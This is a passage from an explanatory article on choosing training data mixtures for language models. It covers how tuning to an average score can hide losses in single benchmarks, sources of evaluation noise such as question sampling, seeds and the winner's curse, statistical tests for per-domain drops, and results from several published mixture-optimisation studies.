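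The best-overall mixture has the highest overall average by definition, so a mixture chosen in any other way can at most equal it. But the gap was large enough to see in a plot, which means that different mixtures score best on the development and unseen benchmarks. This is the same kind of conflict as the one between mathematics and reading in the invented example.

The advice to use every benchmark also has a drawback, because the unseen benchmarks no longer provide an independent check once a developer uses them to choose a mixture. The developer then needs new held-out benchmarks to find out whether the mixture is better in general or only on these 17.

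It also leaves open how to combine the two groups. Chen and colleagues define the overall score as the unweighted mean across all domains. Guo and colleagues, who took their scores from the same dataset, average the development benchmarks and the unseen benchmarks separately, then take the mean of the two averages. Under this definition, each of the five unseen benchmarks counts 2.4 times as much as each of the 12 development benchmarks.

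The choice of averaging formula can change which mixture wins. Suppose mixture A averages 62.0 on the development benchmarks and 54.0 on the unseen ones, while mixture B averages 60.0 and 57.5. A wins by 59.6 to 59.3 in a plain mean of all 17 benchmarks, but B wins by 58.8 to 58.0 when the two group averages are weighted equally. Both formulas seem neutral, and a developer could easily call either result "the average score".

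### Which benchmarks respond to the mixture

Chen and colleagues plotted all the models' scores on each benchmark and found that scores on IFEval and HumanEval varied a lot between mixtures, while scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the easier GSM8K varied little.

IFEval's sensitivity makes sense because the mixtures contain different amounts of data written for exact instruction following, with about 2,200 training examples in the first mixture above and about 9,500 in the second. Benchmarks whose scores vary widely have more influence on the average, so a search over these mixtures will tend to favor those that do well on IFEval.

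Chen and colleagues interpret the narrow ranges for MATH and GSM8K as a sign that mathematics is robust to changes in the mixture. Another possible reason is that nearly all the mixtures contained plenty of mathematics. It makes up between 32% and 45% of each of the three mixtures in the table. If extra mathematics data helps less and less, moving between those two shares won't change the scores much, but cutting the share to 2% still might. The experiment is better evidence about mixtures fairly close to the hand-made one than about extreme ones.

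The gap between the best and worst mixtures was generally smaller for larger models. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more in pretraining and so depend less on the fine-tuning data. HumanEval scores varied widely among the half-billion-parameter models and much less among the larger ones. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, stayed sensitive to the mixture at every size.

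A smaller spread helps users, because a bad choice of mixture then does less harm. But HumanEval also has less effect on which mixture scores best overall at 7 billion parameters than at half a billion, so a mixture can more easily come first while doing badly at programming. Conversely, when a developer uses small proxy models to pick a mixture, differences in programming may decide the choice even though they will mostly disappear in the large model.

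To estimate which training datasets mattered for which benchmarks, Chen and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to each benchmark separately. This time, each dataset had its own σ in the correlation between two mixtures:

exp(−[(p₁ − q₁)² / 2σ₁² + … + (p₁₇ − q₁₇)² / 2σ₁₇²])

If σⱼ is small, a slight change in dataset j's share can change the score a lot, so the dataset counts as important. By this measure, far fewer datasets were important for the 7-billion-parameter model than for the half-billion one. The results for the 3-billion and 7-billion models were mostly alike, which suggests that a 3-billion proxy predicts the larger model's response better than a half-billion one.

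Chen and colleagues had 256 runs at the smallest size but only 76 at the largest. Weak effects are harder to detect with fewer runs, which could explain some of the apparent decline in important datasets. The measure also has no sign, so a dataset that damages a benchmark gets the same small σ as one that improves it. A developer who wants to repair a weak domain therefore can't tell from σ alone whether to add more of an important dataset or remove some.

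### Losses during training

Besides comparing finished models, Chen and colleagues tested models at intervals during fine-tuning, using a tenth of the validation data to save time. Scores rose on many benchmarks, but on TruthfulQA and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, some models became worse than the base model they started from. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when training on new material damages an ability the model already had.

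The mixture affected how much the models forgot. On TruthfulQA, the best-overall mixture lost less than the others in the plot. Chen and colleagues think this is because it contained enough data resembling the skills that TruthfulQA tests, so the model kept training on them. They compare this to rehearsal, an established technique of mixing old material into new training to prevent forgetting. They didn't test the explanation, for example by removing that data from the mixture and retraining.

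In this case, tuning to the average seems to have helped a domain that was at risk. TruthfulQA scores are sensitive to the mixture at every size, so a mixture that causes a lot of forgetting there also lowers the average. Tuning to the average would give less protection to a benchmark whose scores vary less across mixtures.

Ranking mixtures against one another can also hide forgetting. If every mixture lowers the score on some benchmark, the one that lowers it least still ranks first there, even though the finished model is worse on that benchmark than the base model. To catch this, a developer has to test the base model too and compare the finished models with it.

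### The researchers' own caveat

Chen and colleagues write that choosing a mixture by its overall mean score gives the highest average but "can inadvertently mask suboptimal or even degraded performance in individual domains". They recommend that researchers who care especially about certain tests, such as those for safety or ethics, consider measures more robust than the arithmetic mean. As alternatives, they suggest giving some domains more weight or treating the domains as separate goals to pursue together.

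They didn't try any of these alternatives, although their dataset makes some of them easy to test. Anyone can re-rank the same 76 models by a different formula, without training a new one, and check whether the new winner is still at the bottom on HumanEval. But the dataset only covers mixtures that were trained, so if none of the 76 models does well on every benchmark, a better formula can only pick a different compromise.

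Guo and colleagues trained a language model to choose among these mixtures, using the 3-billion-parameter runs for training and applying what it learned to the 7-billion-parameter ones. They rewarded it only for the overall score and left balancing competing goals to future work. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a later set of models, adapts ADMIRE-BayesOpt to maximise a geometric mean instead, because the arithmetic mean can be high even when the score in one area is far below the rest.

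## Are the per-domain drops real or noise?

In Chen and colleagues' runs, the model trained on the mixture with the best average score came last of 76 on HumanEval. One model had to come last even if all of them program equally well. The drop is real only if the mixture would probably do badly again with new questions and a new training run. The choice of questions and the training run both add noise, and together they could account for the whole HumanEval result, although nothing published so far shows that they did.

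### The error in a benchmark score

A benchmark is a sample of questions. With 164 other programming problems of the same kind, the same model would get a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how different that score would typically be. If a model answers a proportion p of N questions correctly,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

HumanEval has 164 problems, and the 7-billion-parameter models score around 92%, so the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 164) = 0.021, or 2.1 points. A score usually falls within two standard errors of the true score, so a model that scores 92% could have a true score anywhere from 88% to 96%. All 76 models scored between about 89% and 94%, a narrower range than the uncertainty for a single model.

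The formula gives the largest error possible at that score. If a model gets several attempts at each problem and earns partial credit, the error is smaller. Chen and colleagues don't say how they scored HumanEval or how many questions the other benchmarks contain, so the table shows the standard error, in points, for two possible benchmark sizes.

| Benchmark | Typical score | Range across mixtures | Standard error, 1,000 questions | Standard error, 10,000 questions |
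|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 19.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| TriviaQA | 62 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Natural Questions | 27 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

With 1,000 questions, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of 76 models is about one standard error or less on each of these tests. With 10,000 questions, the gap is only two to three and a half standard errors.

### Two models, the same questions

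These figures exaggerate the noise in a comparison, because all 76 models answered the same questions. If a set of problems happens to be hard, it is hard for everyone, and the difference between two models changes less than either score. For models A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is large when the two models tend to get the same questions right. A paired comparison uses this to reduce noise by looking at the difference between the models on each question.

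Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently on different tries. Pairing removes much of the data noise, and averaging over many answers removes prediction noise. For two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, Wang calculates that a gap must reach 11 points to be statistically significant with neither method, 8 points with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 points with both.

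Prediction noise can be large on small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on AIME'24, which has only 30 mathematics problems, and found that accuracy varied by up to 15% without any retraining.

Pairing helps more when the two models' results differ on fewer problems. Suppose A solves 154 HumanEval problems and B solves 146, a gap of about 5 points. If A solved nine problems that B missed and B solved one that A missed, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time between equally good models. If those counts were 16 and 8, it would arise about 15% of the time. The scores are the same in both cases, so a developer needs the results for each problem to tell them apart.

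When those results aren't available, Wang offers a rule of thumb drawn from more than 100,000 pairs of models. If each model answers each question once, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as that of a single score. For HumanEval scores around 0.92, the standard error of the difference is therefore about 2.1 points, which implies an error of 1.5 points for each model. Random errors of that size would spread 76 equally good models over about 7 points, more than the observed spread of about 5.

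If the models had one attempt at each problem, noise could explain the entire range. If Chen and colleagues averaged over many attempts, Wang's figures imply that noise would produce a spread of only 2 to 4 points, and something else would have to explain the rest. Either way, the lowest score is only about 2.5 points below the middle of the range, which is too little to establish a per-domain drop relative to a typical mixture.

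### What one training run leaves unknown

Training also involves chance. A number called the seed determines the order of the training examples and the random starting values of any newly added parameters. Two runs on the same mixture with different seeds produce different models, and adding more questions to the benchmark doesn't make this difference go away. The 460 runs include no such repeats. (Chen and colleagues average some results over five independent runs, but those are repeats of the search.)

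Changing only the random seed can shift a score more than the effects a developer is trying to measure. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between datasets. They then repeated one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or the training recipe.

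They also calculated how many runs a reliable comparison would take. To detect a true difference Δ in 90% of cases, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each mixture needs about

n = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With their σ of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points requires 11 runs per mixture, and one of 3.2 points requires 40. But three runs are too few to measure σ well, and its 95% confidence interval stretches from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

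*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) found less variation. It fine-tuned several models to write Nepali in the Latin alphabet and scored the output by its overlap with reference texts. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.6 to 1.0 points, similar to the uncertainty from the choice of test items, but one run of Qwen2.5-3B, which Chen and colleagues also used, failed altogether. Variation also depends on the test. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), five fine-tuning seeds gave nearly identical accuracy on some language-understanding tasks and clearly different accuracy on others, so an estimate of σ from one benchmark can't be assumed to apply to another.

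Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On Natural Questions, more pairs differed significantly than chance in the questions and answers would produce. On HellaSwag, fewer did. A 1.5-point gap on Natural Questions could therefore be statistically significant even if the mixture didn't cause it.

The 460 runs contain some indirect information about seed noise, because similar mixtures serve as imperfect repeats of each other. If HumanEval scores rise smoothly with the share of coding data, the scatter around that curve gives a rough estimate of the noise. The Gaussian process in ADMIRE-BayesOpt includes a term for this noise, but the paper doesn't report its fitted value. The half-billion-parameter models are best suited to this estimate because there are 256 of them.

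### The winner's curse

When a developer picks the data mixture with the highest of many noisy scores, that mixture is usually both good and lucky, so its score overstates how good it is, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

For a rough idea of its size, suppose that every benchmark score has an independent random error of 1.5 points, the HumanEval figure from above. The average of 17 scores then has an error of 1.5 / √17 = 0.36 points. If all 76 mixtures were equally good, the best average would still beat the worst by about 1.8 points. The actual gap is about 3 points, so under this assumption the mixtures do differ, but luck also contributes. A range of 3 points among 76 models implies a standard deviation of about 0.62. If both the real differences and the errors follow a bell curve, the share of the winner's lead that comes from luck is

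0.36² / 0.62² ≈ 1/3

The winner leads a typical mixture by about 1.5 points, so roughly half a point of that is luck. The 0.16 points that Chen and colleagues gained by searching with larger models is well within the error.

We can use the same assumptions to estimate how often the worst-overall mixture would beat the best-overall one by chance. If the best mixture's true lead were 3 points on every benchmark, the measured leads would scatter around 3 with a standard deviation of about 2. The worst mixture would then win on about one of the 17 benchmarks on average, and on three or more about one time in eight. Chen and colleagues report reversals in "several" cases, which is slightly more than this calculation predicts and so is weak evidence of real trade-offs.

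Coming last on one benchmark is also less surprising than it sounds. A mixture chosen at random has a 1 in 76 chance of coming last on any given benchmark, but about a 20% chance of coming last on at least one of 17. The chance is lower for a mixture with a high average, but not negligible. A mixture is also likely to have been unlucky on the benchmark where it did worst, so a second training run would probably give a better HumanEval score.

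On public leaderboards, scores near the top tend to be too high and scores near the bottom too low. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *SOTA or Luck?*. They repeatedly drew random subsets of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each subset, and compared the winner's score on that subset with its score on the full set. After rescaling for subset size, they estimated that the top score was inflated by 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, the correction lowered the two leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation.

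They also checked the correction by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Using more tasks also reduces the inflation, but it shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many.

Developers can use the same split when they tune a mixture. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the problem for prompts, which developers often tune by trying many versions on the same questions. Their method repeatedly divides a fresh set of questions in two, using one part to choose among the candidates and the other to score the choice. In tests with eleven models, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had helped. HumanEval is too small to split this way, because a score on half of its problems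 would have a standard error of 3 points.

Splitting the questions doesn't protect a developer who picks a mixture from a surrogate's predictions. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a fitted model is accurate on typical data and the samples are split, yet the option with the highest predicted value is worthless. Searching for the highest prediction favors options that the model overestimates, and these tend to be the ones with little data. For mixtures, those are the lopsided ones that few proxy runs cover. The only safe check is to train a model on the chosen mixture and test it on every domain.

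### Which benchmarks separate models reliably

A gap of 2 points may mean a lot on one benchmark and nothing on another. Heineman and colleagues, whose signal-to-noise ratio came up earlier in connection with bits-per-byte, define its two parts as

signal = (highest − lowest score across models) / mean score

noise = standard deviation over one model's last n checkpoints / mean score

Checkpoints are copies of the model saved during training, so this measure of noise needs no extra runs.

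To test whether variation between checkpoints can stand in for variation between seeds, the researchers trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between checkpoints also varied a lot between these runs (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). A developer can therefore get from a single run a fair idea of which benchmarks are sensitive to the seed, at least in pretraining. The researchers didn't test fine-tuning.

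The ratio of signal to noise also predicted which benchmarks are useful for choosing data. It accounted for 63% of the variation in how consistently benchmarks ranked datasets between small and billion-parameter models, while neither signal nor noise alone explained that variation. *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026) lists this analysis among the new methods used to evaluate the Olmo 3 base models.

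The next table gives some of their results for models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Signal | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 13.5% | 0.3% | 47.0 |
| HellaSwag | 6.1% | 0.3% | 23.9 |
| GSM8K | 43.4% | 5.3% | 8.2 |
| HumanEval | 39.5% | 6.3% | 6.3 |
| Average of all 30 tasks | 12.8% | 3.5% | 3.7 |
| MMLU | 7.8% | 2.3% | 3.4 |
| BoolQ | 4.8% | 1.6% | 3.0 |

TriviaQA separates these models best because its scores barely change between checkpoints. HumanEval has a much larger signal but about twenty times the noise. At this size, the average of all 30 tasks separates the models even less well than HumanEval does.

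A benchmark with a high ratio here may still be unable to separate two data mixtures, because the signal at this size comes from models built by different organizations, which differ in much more than their data. Chen and colleagues compared fine-tuned versions of a single model, whose TriviaQA scores span only 1 point. If those versions had the same relative noise as in the table, 76 equally good ones would span about 0.9 points. Fine-tuning may have a different noise level, but TriviaQA's high ratio doesn't justify trusting such a small gap.

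Adding questions doesn't always make a benchmark more reliable. A sample of 1,000 questions from ARC Easy predicted the ranking of larger models better than all of MMLU, which has more than ten times as many. Within MMLU, 16 subjects had a higher ratio than the full test. Faulty questions may be part of the reason. Ten of the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios were also among the 20 in which at least 5% of questions have errors.

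Wang points out that any measure of noise based on checkpoints or seeds misses the effect of which questions are on the test. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so a model could get exactly the same score each time and still score well only because those questions happen to suit it. Averaging over checkpoints does reduce prediction noise. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, averaging each model's answers over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the models from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

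### A test for a per-domain drop

A developer who suspects that a tuned mixture has damaged programming should start by training new models. The run that won the search was partly lucky, so comparing it with the reference mixture carries that luck into the result. Both mixtures need several new runs with different seeds, and all the models should answer the same questions several times. If there are S runs per mixture, the standard error of the measured drop is roughly

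√(q² + 2s² / S)

where s is the standard deviation between seeds and q is the error from the choice of questions, after pairing. If q is 1 point and s is 1.5 points, the standard error is 2.3 points with one run per mixture, 1.4 with five and 1.1 with twenty. It never falls below 1, however many models the developer trains, because only more questions can reduce q.

Testing many benchmarks creates false alarms. If nothing has changed and each of 17 independent tests has a 5% false alarm rate, there is a 58% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the false alarm rate allowed for each test to 0.3%. With a standard error of 2.1 points, a drop on HumanEval would then have to reach 5.8 points to be statistically significant, which is more than the gap between the highest and lowest HumanEval scores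 among the 76 models. A developer who cares mainly about programming can avoid this correction by naming HumanEval as the main test before seeing any results.

Strict thresholds make it easy to miss real losses. Suppose the tuned mixture truly lowers the HumanEval score by 3 points. With a standard error of 2.1, an uncorrected test detects the drop only 41% of the time, and a corrected one 9% of the time. Because HumanEval is small, either test will probably find no significant drop even though the model has become worse.

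A non-inferiority test avoids this problem by reversing the burden of proof. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an established one. The developer first states a margin M, the largest drop that would be acceptable, and then assumes that the mixture has failed unless the data show otherwise. The mixture passes if

measured drop + 1.645 × standard error < M

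The left side is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, so a mixture whose true drop is M or more will pass at most about 5% of the time. (With only a few seeds, the multiplier should be somewhat larger than 1.645, because the standard error is itself uncertain.)

Suppose the margin on HumanEval is 2 points. With a standard error of 2.1, a mixture with no measured drop still fails, because its true drop could be as large as 3.5 points. For a harmless mixture to pass 80% of the time, the standard error would have to be about 0.8 points. By Wang's rule of thumb, that takes around 1,100 problems, nearly seven times as many as HumanEval has. This estimate leaves out seed variance. Widening the margin to 5 points would make the test easy to pass, but the developer would then be accepting a 4-point loss.

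If a mixture must pass on every benchmark, the developer doesn't need to correct for false reassurance, because one lucky result isn't enough to pass. But if each of 17 independent tests passes a harmless mixture 80% of the time, only about 2% of harmless mixtures would pass them all. It makes more sense to set margins for the few domains where a loss would matter most and to build larger tests for those.

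A drop can also be statistically reliable without being a loss of ability. In the Greek experiments, all 12 fine-tuned models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared with the original scored lower on commonsense questions, with a deficit of 3.0 points. When the researchers asked the same questions in a format that restricted the form of the answer, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points. The models could still answer the questions but had become worse at giving answers in the form the scoring program required.

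## Do other tuned mixtures lower performance in some domains?

Many tuned mixtures lower performance in some domains. Published results show losses in both pretraining and fine-tuning, ranging from fractions of a point to 14 points on a single benchmark. A few tuned mixtures improve every domain that the researchers measured. The results depend a lot on the reference mixture, and the same tuned mixture can look harmless compared with one reference and harmful compared with another.

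### A mixture tuned for code

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an example. Poolside builds models for programming, and it used a program called AutoMixer to choose the pretraining mixture for its model Laguna XS.2. Poolside started from a hand-made mixture of more than 50 groups of data and drew about 60 random mixtures around it. It trained a proxy model with about half a billion parameters on each mixture for about 60 billion tokens, then fitted a separate surrogate for each of five capability groups: coding, mathematical reasoning, STEM knowledge, commonsense reasoning and general knowledge.

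AutoMixer looks for the mixture p that minimises

−[w₁f₁(p) + w₂f₂(p) + … + w₅f₅(p)] + λ · D(p, p⁰)

Here fⱼ is the predicted score in group j and wⱼ is the weight that Poolside gave that group. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved from the hand-made mixture p⁰, and λ sets the penalty for moving. AutoMixer also caps the sum of the changes in the shares. The penalty and the cap both apply to the shares, so they stop the mixture from collapsing onto a few sources, but neither sets a limit on how far a benchmark score can fall.

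Poolside compared the tuned mixture with the hand-made one using 3-billion-parameter models trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. With the tuned mixture, scores rose on 11 of the 15 benchmarks Poolside lists and fell on four. The table shows nine of the 15.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Writing short programs | +43% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | +41% |
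| LiveCodeBench | Programming (held out of the search) | +39% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | +25% |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | +5% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | −0.9% |
| HellaSwag | Everyday reasoning | −1.3% |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | −1.4% |
| ARC-C | School science | −6.8% |

These changes are relative, so if the model had scored 50% on ARC-C, a 6.8% fall would be 3.4 points. ARC-C has 1,172 questions, so by Wang's rule of thumb that would be about 2.3 standard errors. At plausible scores, the falls on WinoGrande and PIQA would each be less than one standard error, so either could be due to chance. But all four scores fell, which is harder to explain by chance.

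Poolside writes that the losses are not surprising "given the optimization objectives we chose". It wanted a coding model, and most of the benchmarks it lists as targets test coding. It also had a separate surrogate for commonsense reasoning, and had seen that conversational and knowledge-rich text improved it. So Poolside had the information to protect commonsense reasoning, but its target gave more weight to other things. The mixture used for Laguna XS.2 was 31% raw code, 25% synthetic data and text related to code, and only 0.7% books.

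Poolside chose the emphasis and published the losses, but an average would have hidden them. The mean relative change across the 15 benchmarks is +22.5%, and it would have been +23.2% if the four scores that fell had stayed the same.

### One corpus, several targets

A target can unintentionally favour some domains. In *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tuned the mixture of one corpus, SlimPajama, for three targets and got three very different mixtures. SlimPajama is a public collection with seven source domains: arXiv papers, books, GitHub code, StackExchange questions and answers, Wikipedia, and two sets of web pages, C4 and CommonCrawl.

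Their method needs few proxy runs. They train one small model, a "data expert", on each source domain alone. To imitate a model trained on a mixture, they average the experts' predictions, weighted by the shares:

P(next token) = p₁P₁(next token) + … + p₇P₇(next token)

This blend predicts loss values poorly but ranks mixtures well, and it is useful as an extra input to other surrogates. With 25 training mixtures, adding it raised the rank correlation of a simple linear surrogate from 0.65 to 0.95.

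The three targets were the average loss on the seven source domains, the average loss on questions and answers from four benchmarks, and the sum of the two. For each target, Belenki and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model for 100 billion tokens on the best mixture, then tested it on ten other benchmarks. The table also includes two untuned mixtures for comparison. Lower perplexity is better.

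| Mixture | Share of web pages and books | Perplexity on source domains | Perplexity on benchmark questions | Average accuracy on ten held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for source domains | 45.5% | 8.04 | 22.89 | 35.2 |
| Tuned for benchmark questions | 99.4% | 10.44 | 19.96 | 38.2 |
| Tuned for both | 91.5% | 9.26 | 20.59 | 38.3 |
| Equal shares | 42.9% | 8.08 | 22.86 | 35.9 |
| Proportional to size | 82.8% | 8.45 | 20.81 | 37.0 |

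The first two tuned mixtures each scored best on the target they were tuned for, but the third, tuned for both targets, did not. Its two average losses (the logarithms of the perplexities) add up to 5.25, which is worse than the 5.17 for untuned proportional shares. The mixture with the best average over the source domains had the lowest accuracy of the eight mixtures tested.

The mixture tuned for benchmark questions is more worrying. The search gave no data to code, arXiv papers, StackExchange or Wikipedia, and the researchers then raised each share to 0.14% to avoid exact zeros. Perplexity on the source domains was 30% higher than with the first mixture. None of the ten held-out tests involves programming, so their average couldn't reflect any loss in that domain. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen a 2.3-point improvement over a mixture with equal shares.

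Models that predict code better also seem to do slightly worse on the tests. In a set of models with 510 million parameters, the correlation between how well a model predicted GitHub code and its accuracy on the ten tests was −0.34. Models that predicted web pages better tended to have higher accuracy, with correlations of 0.74 for CommonCrawl and 0.77 for C4.

*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* compares four targets in a larger model, which has 55 billion parameters but uses only 1.2 billion for each token. Each target is a weighted average of the same seven benchmarks. The balanced target gives every benchmark between 10% and 20% of the weight, and the other three favour mathematics, code or knowledge. The knowledge target gives HumanEval and MATH 4% each, so a 10-point fall on both would lower the weighted average by only 0.8 points. The paper reports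 only the weighted averages for the three specialised targets, so any losses on single benchmarks are unknown.

The balanced mixture does come with separate scores, and we can reweight them to see how it would do on the specialised targets.

| Target | Mixture tuned for that target | Balanced mixture, reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 49.7 | 50.4 |
| Code | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| Knowledge | 56.5 | 57.1 |

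The balanced mixture is slightly ahead on all three, which is odd. Three competing methods show the same pattern on the mathematics target, so the specialised runs probably differed from the balanced ones in something besides the target. We therefore can't use these numbers to measure what a developer loses by specialising.

### Which mixture is the reference?

The mixture that Belenki and colleagues tuned for both kinds of loss scored higher than equal shares on all ten held-out tests. It scored lower than shares proportional to size on three of them: WebQuestions (6.1 against 6.9), Natural Questions (3.1 against 3.9) and TriviaQA (14.7 against 15.7). All three test recall of facts. The average across the ten tests still rose by 1.3 points.

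Both comparisons are legitimate. But proportional shares were the stronger reference, and a stronger reference leaves less room for improving every score at once.

Comparing a tuned mixture with a strong reference doesn't always reveal losses, however. In the balanced test of the capacity-aware law, the reference was the best of many hand-designed recipes that the researchers had compared by grid search on the large model itself. The tuned mixture beat it on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 points on MMLU and up to 9.7 on HumanEval. This is good evidence that tuning doesn't have to lower performance in any of the domains a developer measures.

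Mixtures from three rival methods also beat the hand-designed recipe on the weighted average, by 1.8 to 3.0 points. All three scored lower than the recipe on C-Eval, a Chinese exam, by 0.6 to 1.0 points, and two scored lower on MMLU, though differences this small may well be noise. The runner-up, a mixture from *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, beat the winner by larger margins in mathematics, with 2.7 more points on MATH and 1.2 more on GSM8K. A developer who switched from the runner-up to the winner would gain 0.6 points on the weighted average but get a model that was worse at mathematics.

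In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues compared tuned mixtures with a reference mixture that used proportional shares. They changed the list of source domains five times, as developers do when they add and revise datasets, and ended with 64 domains. In billion-parameter models, their best mixture improved benchmark results by 12.0% and reached the reference's final performance in about a third of the training steps. An average gain of that size could still include losses in some domains. Question answering may be one place to look for them, since it got worse in the Olmo 3 trials described earlier while mathematics and code improved.

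*TANDEM* (2026) uses equal shares as its main reference. The method trains two linked copies of a small model, one on the training data alone and one on the training data plus some validation data. Domains whose loss falls most with the extra data get a larger share.

The paper also includes a short proof that equal shares are sometimes already optimal. Suppose the target is the plain average loss over the source domains, and a model does as well on new text from each domain as on the text it trained on. Then a model trained on equal shares is minimising exactly the quantity in the target, so no other mixture can beat it. (The proof assumes that training finds the best possible model, which a finite run doesn't.)

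With plenty of data, the results come close to this. In models with 160 million parameters, tuning lowered the average perplexity only from 25.74 to 25.43, and repeated runs of each method varied by about 0.15. Only arXiv got worse, rising from 11.46 to 11.53, which is too little to matter. If the reference is already close to optimal for the target, moving far from it won't improve the score, so large losses are unlikely.

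### Domains that improve with less data

Real domains sometimes improve when their share of the training data shrinks, unlike those in the invented example with mathematics, coding and reading, where a smaller share always meant a lower score. The best-known claim of this kind comes from DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues published in 2023. They used a small proxy model to tune a mixture of the Pile's source domains, then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on it. Perplexity improved in every domain, including those whose share had shrunk, compared with training on the shares that the Pile's makers had chosen.

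Repetition is one way this can happen. *TANDEM* includes an experiment on a sample of SlimPajama with only 300 million tokens, about as many as the model reads in one training run. Equal shares give each domain 14.3% of the training, so the model reads the small set of arXiv papers about 4.6 times, which leads to overfitting, and reads little more than a third of the web pages. The table shows how tuning the mixture changed perplexity. It also includes Skill-It, an older method that estimates how much training on each domain helps the others.

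| Source domain | Share under TANDEM | Perplexity, equal shares | Perplexity, TANDEM | Perplexity, Skill-It |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 8.9% | 18.05 | 16.85 | 20.93 |
| Books | 8.5% | 65.86 | 52.75 | 52.00 |
| GitHub | 7.6% | 9.37 | 8.99 | 8.77 |
| StackExchange | 11.5% | 17.94 | 18.21 | 16.74 |
| Wikipedia | 7.9% | 34.27 | 32.52 | 40.49 |
| C4 and CommonCrawl | 55.6% together | 71.05 and 63.76 | 56.82 and 51.11 | 57.11 and 49.50 |
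| Average | | 31.53 | 28.07 | 29.24 |

TANDEM gave five domains less data, but performance still improved on four of them. Only StackExchange got worse, by 1.5%. Performance on books improved by 20% even though their share fell from 14.3% to 8.5%, partly because the model trained on fewer repetitions of them and perhaps also because the extra web text helped.

Skill-It's mixture is a much clearer case of a hidden loss. Its average is 2.3 points better than the equal-share mixture's, but its perplexity is 16% higher on arXiv and 18% higher on Wikipedia. A developer would have to read the individual rows of the table to notice these losses.

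Tuning with TANDEM also worsened performance on Wikipedia once the researchers used more data. On the full sample of 6 billion tokens, average perplexity improved from 17.09 to 16.25, while Wikipedia's worsened from 15.26 to 16.02.

DoReMi's result has not held up well on other corpora. In the same experiments, DoReMi's mixture was worse than equal shares in all seven domains when data was scarce, and in six of the seven when it was plentiful. Belenki and colleagues also trained a billion-parameter model on a DoReMi mixture for SlimPajama, taking the shares from an earlier paper. That mixture did better than equal shares on C4, CommonCrawl and Wikipedia but worse on the other four domains.

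Part of the problem is that DoReMi relies on a second model as a reference. If that model trains on equal shares of scarce data, it overfits the small domains and gives misleading signals. The TANDEM paper reports that training the reference model on proportional shares instead lowered DoReMi's average perplexity from 36.91 to 30.83, which was only slightly better than the 30.97 from using proportional shares without DoReMi. The original comparison was with hand-made shares for the Pile, which may have left more room for improvement in every domain than the baselines in the later tests.

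Related domains can also stand in for each other. In *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and Xing (2025) looked for the best way to divide 10 million fine-tuning tokens between medical data and general instructions for a model that answers medical questions. They arrived at 32% medical and 68% general. A model trained on this mixture scored 76.8% on medical questions, compared with 76.4% for one trained on medical data alone. The 0.4-point gap could easily be chance, but even a tie would mean that replacing two thirds of the medical data with general instructions did not measurably lower the medical score. General instructions teach a model to read a question and answer it, which medical questions also require. Training on code probably helps much less on a test of everyday reasoning.

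### When perplexity and accuracy disagree

Li and colleagues also provide what looks like the best evidence against hidden losses in fine-tuning. They model the loss on domain i as

Lᵢ = Cᵢ · [Nᵢ + kᵢ · (N − Nᵢ)^αᵢ]^(−βᵢ) + Eᵢ

where N is the total number of training tokens and Nᵢ is the number from domain i. The term with kᵢ converts data from all the other domains into an equivalent amount of data from domain i. The remaining letters are constants that they fit from small runs, in which they vary the amount of data from one domain at a time. They then choose the shares that give the lowest total loss.

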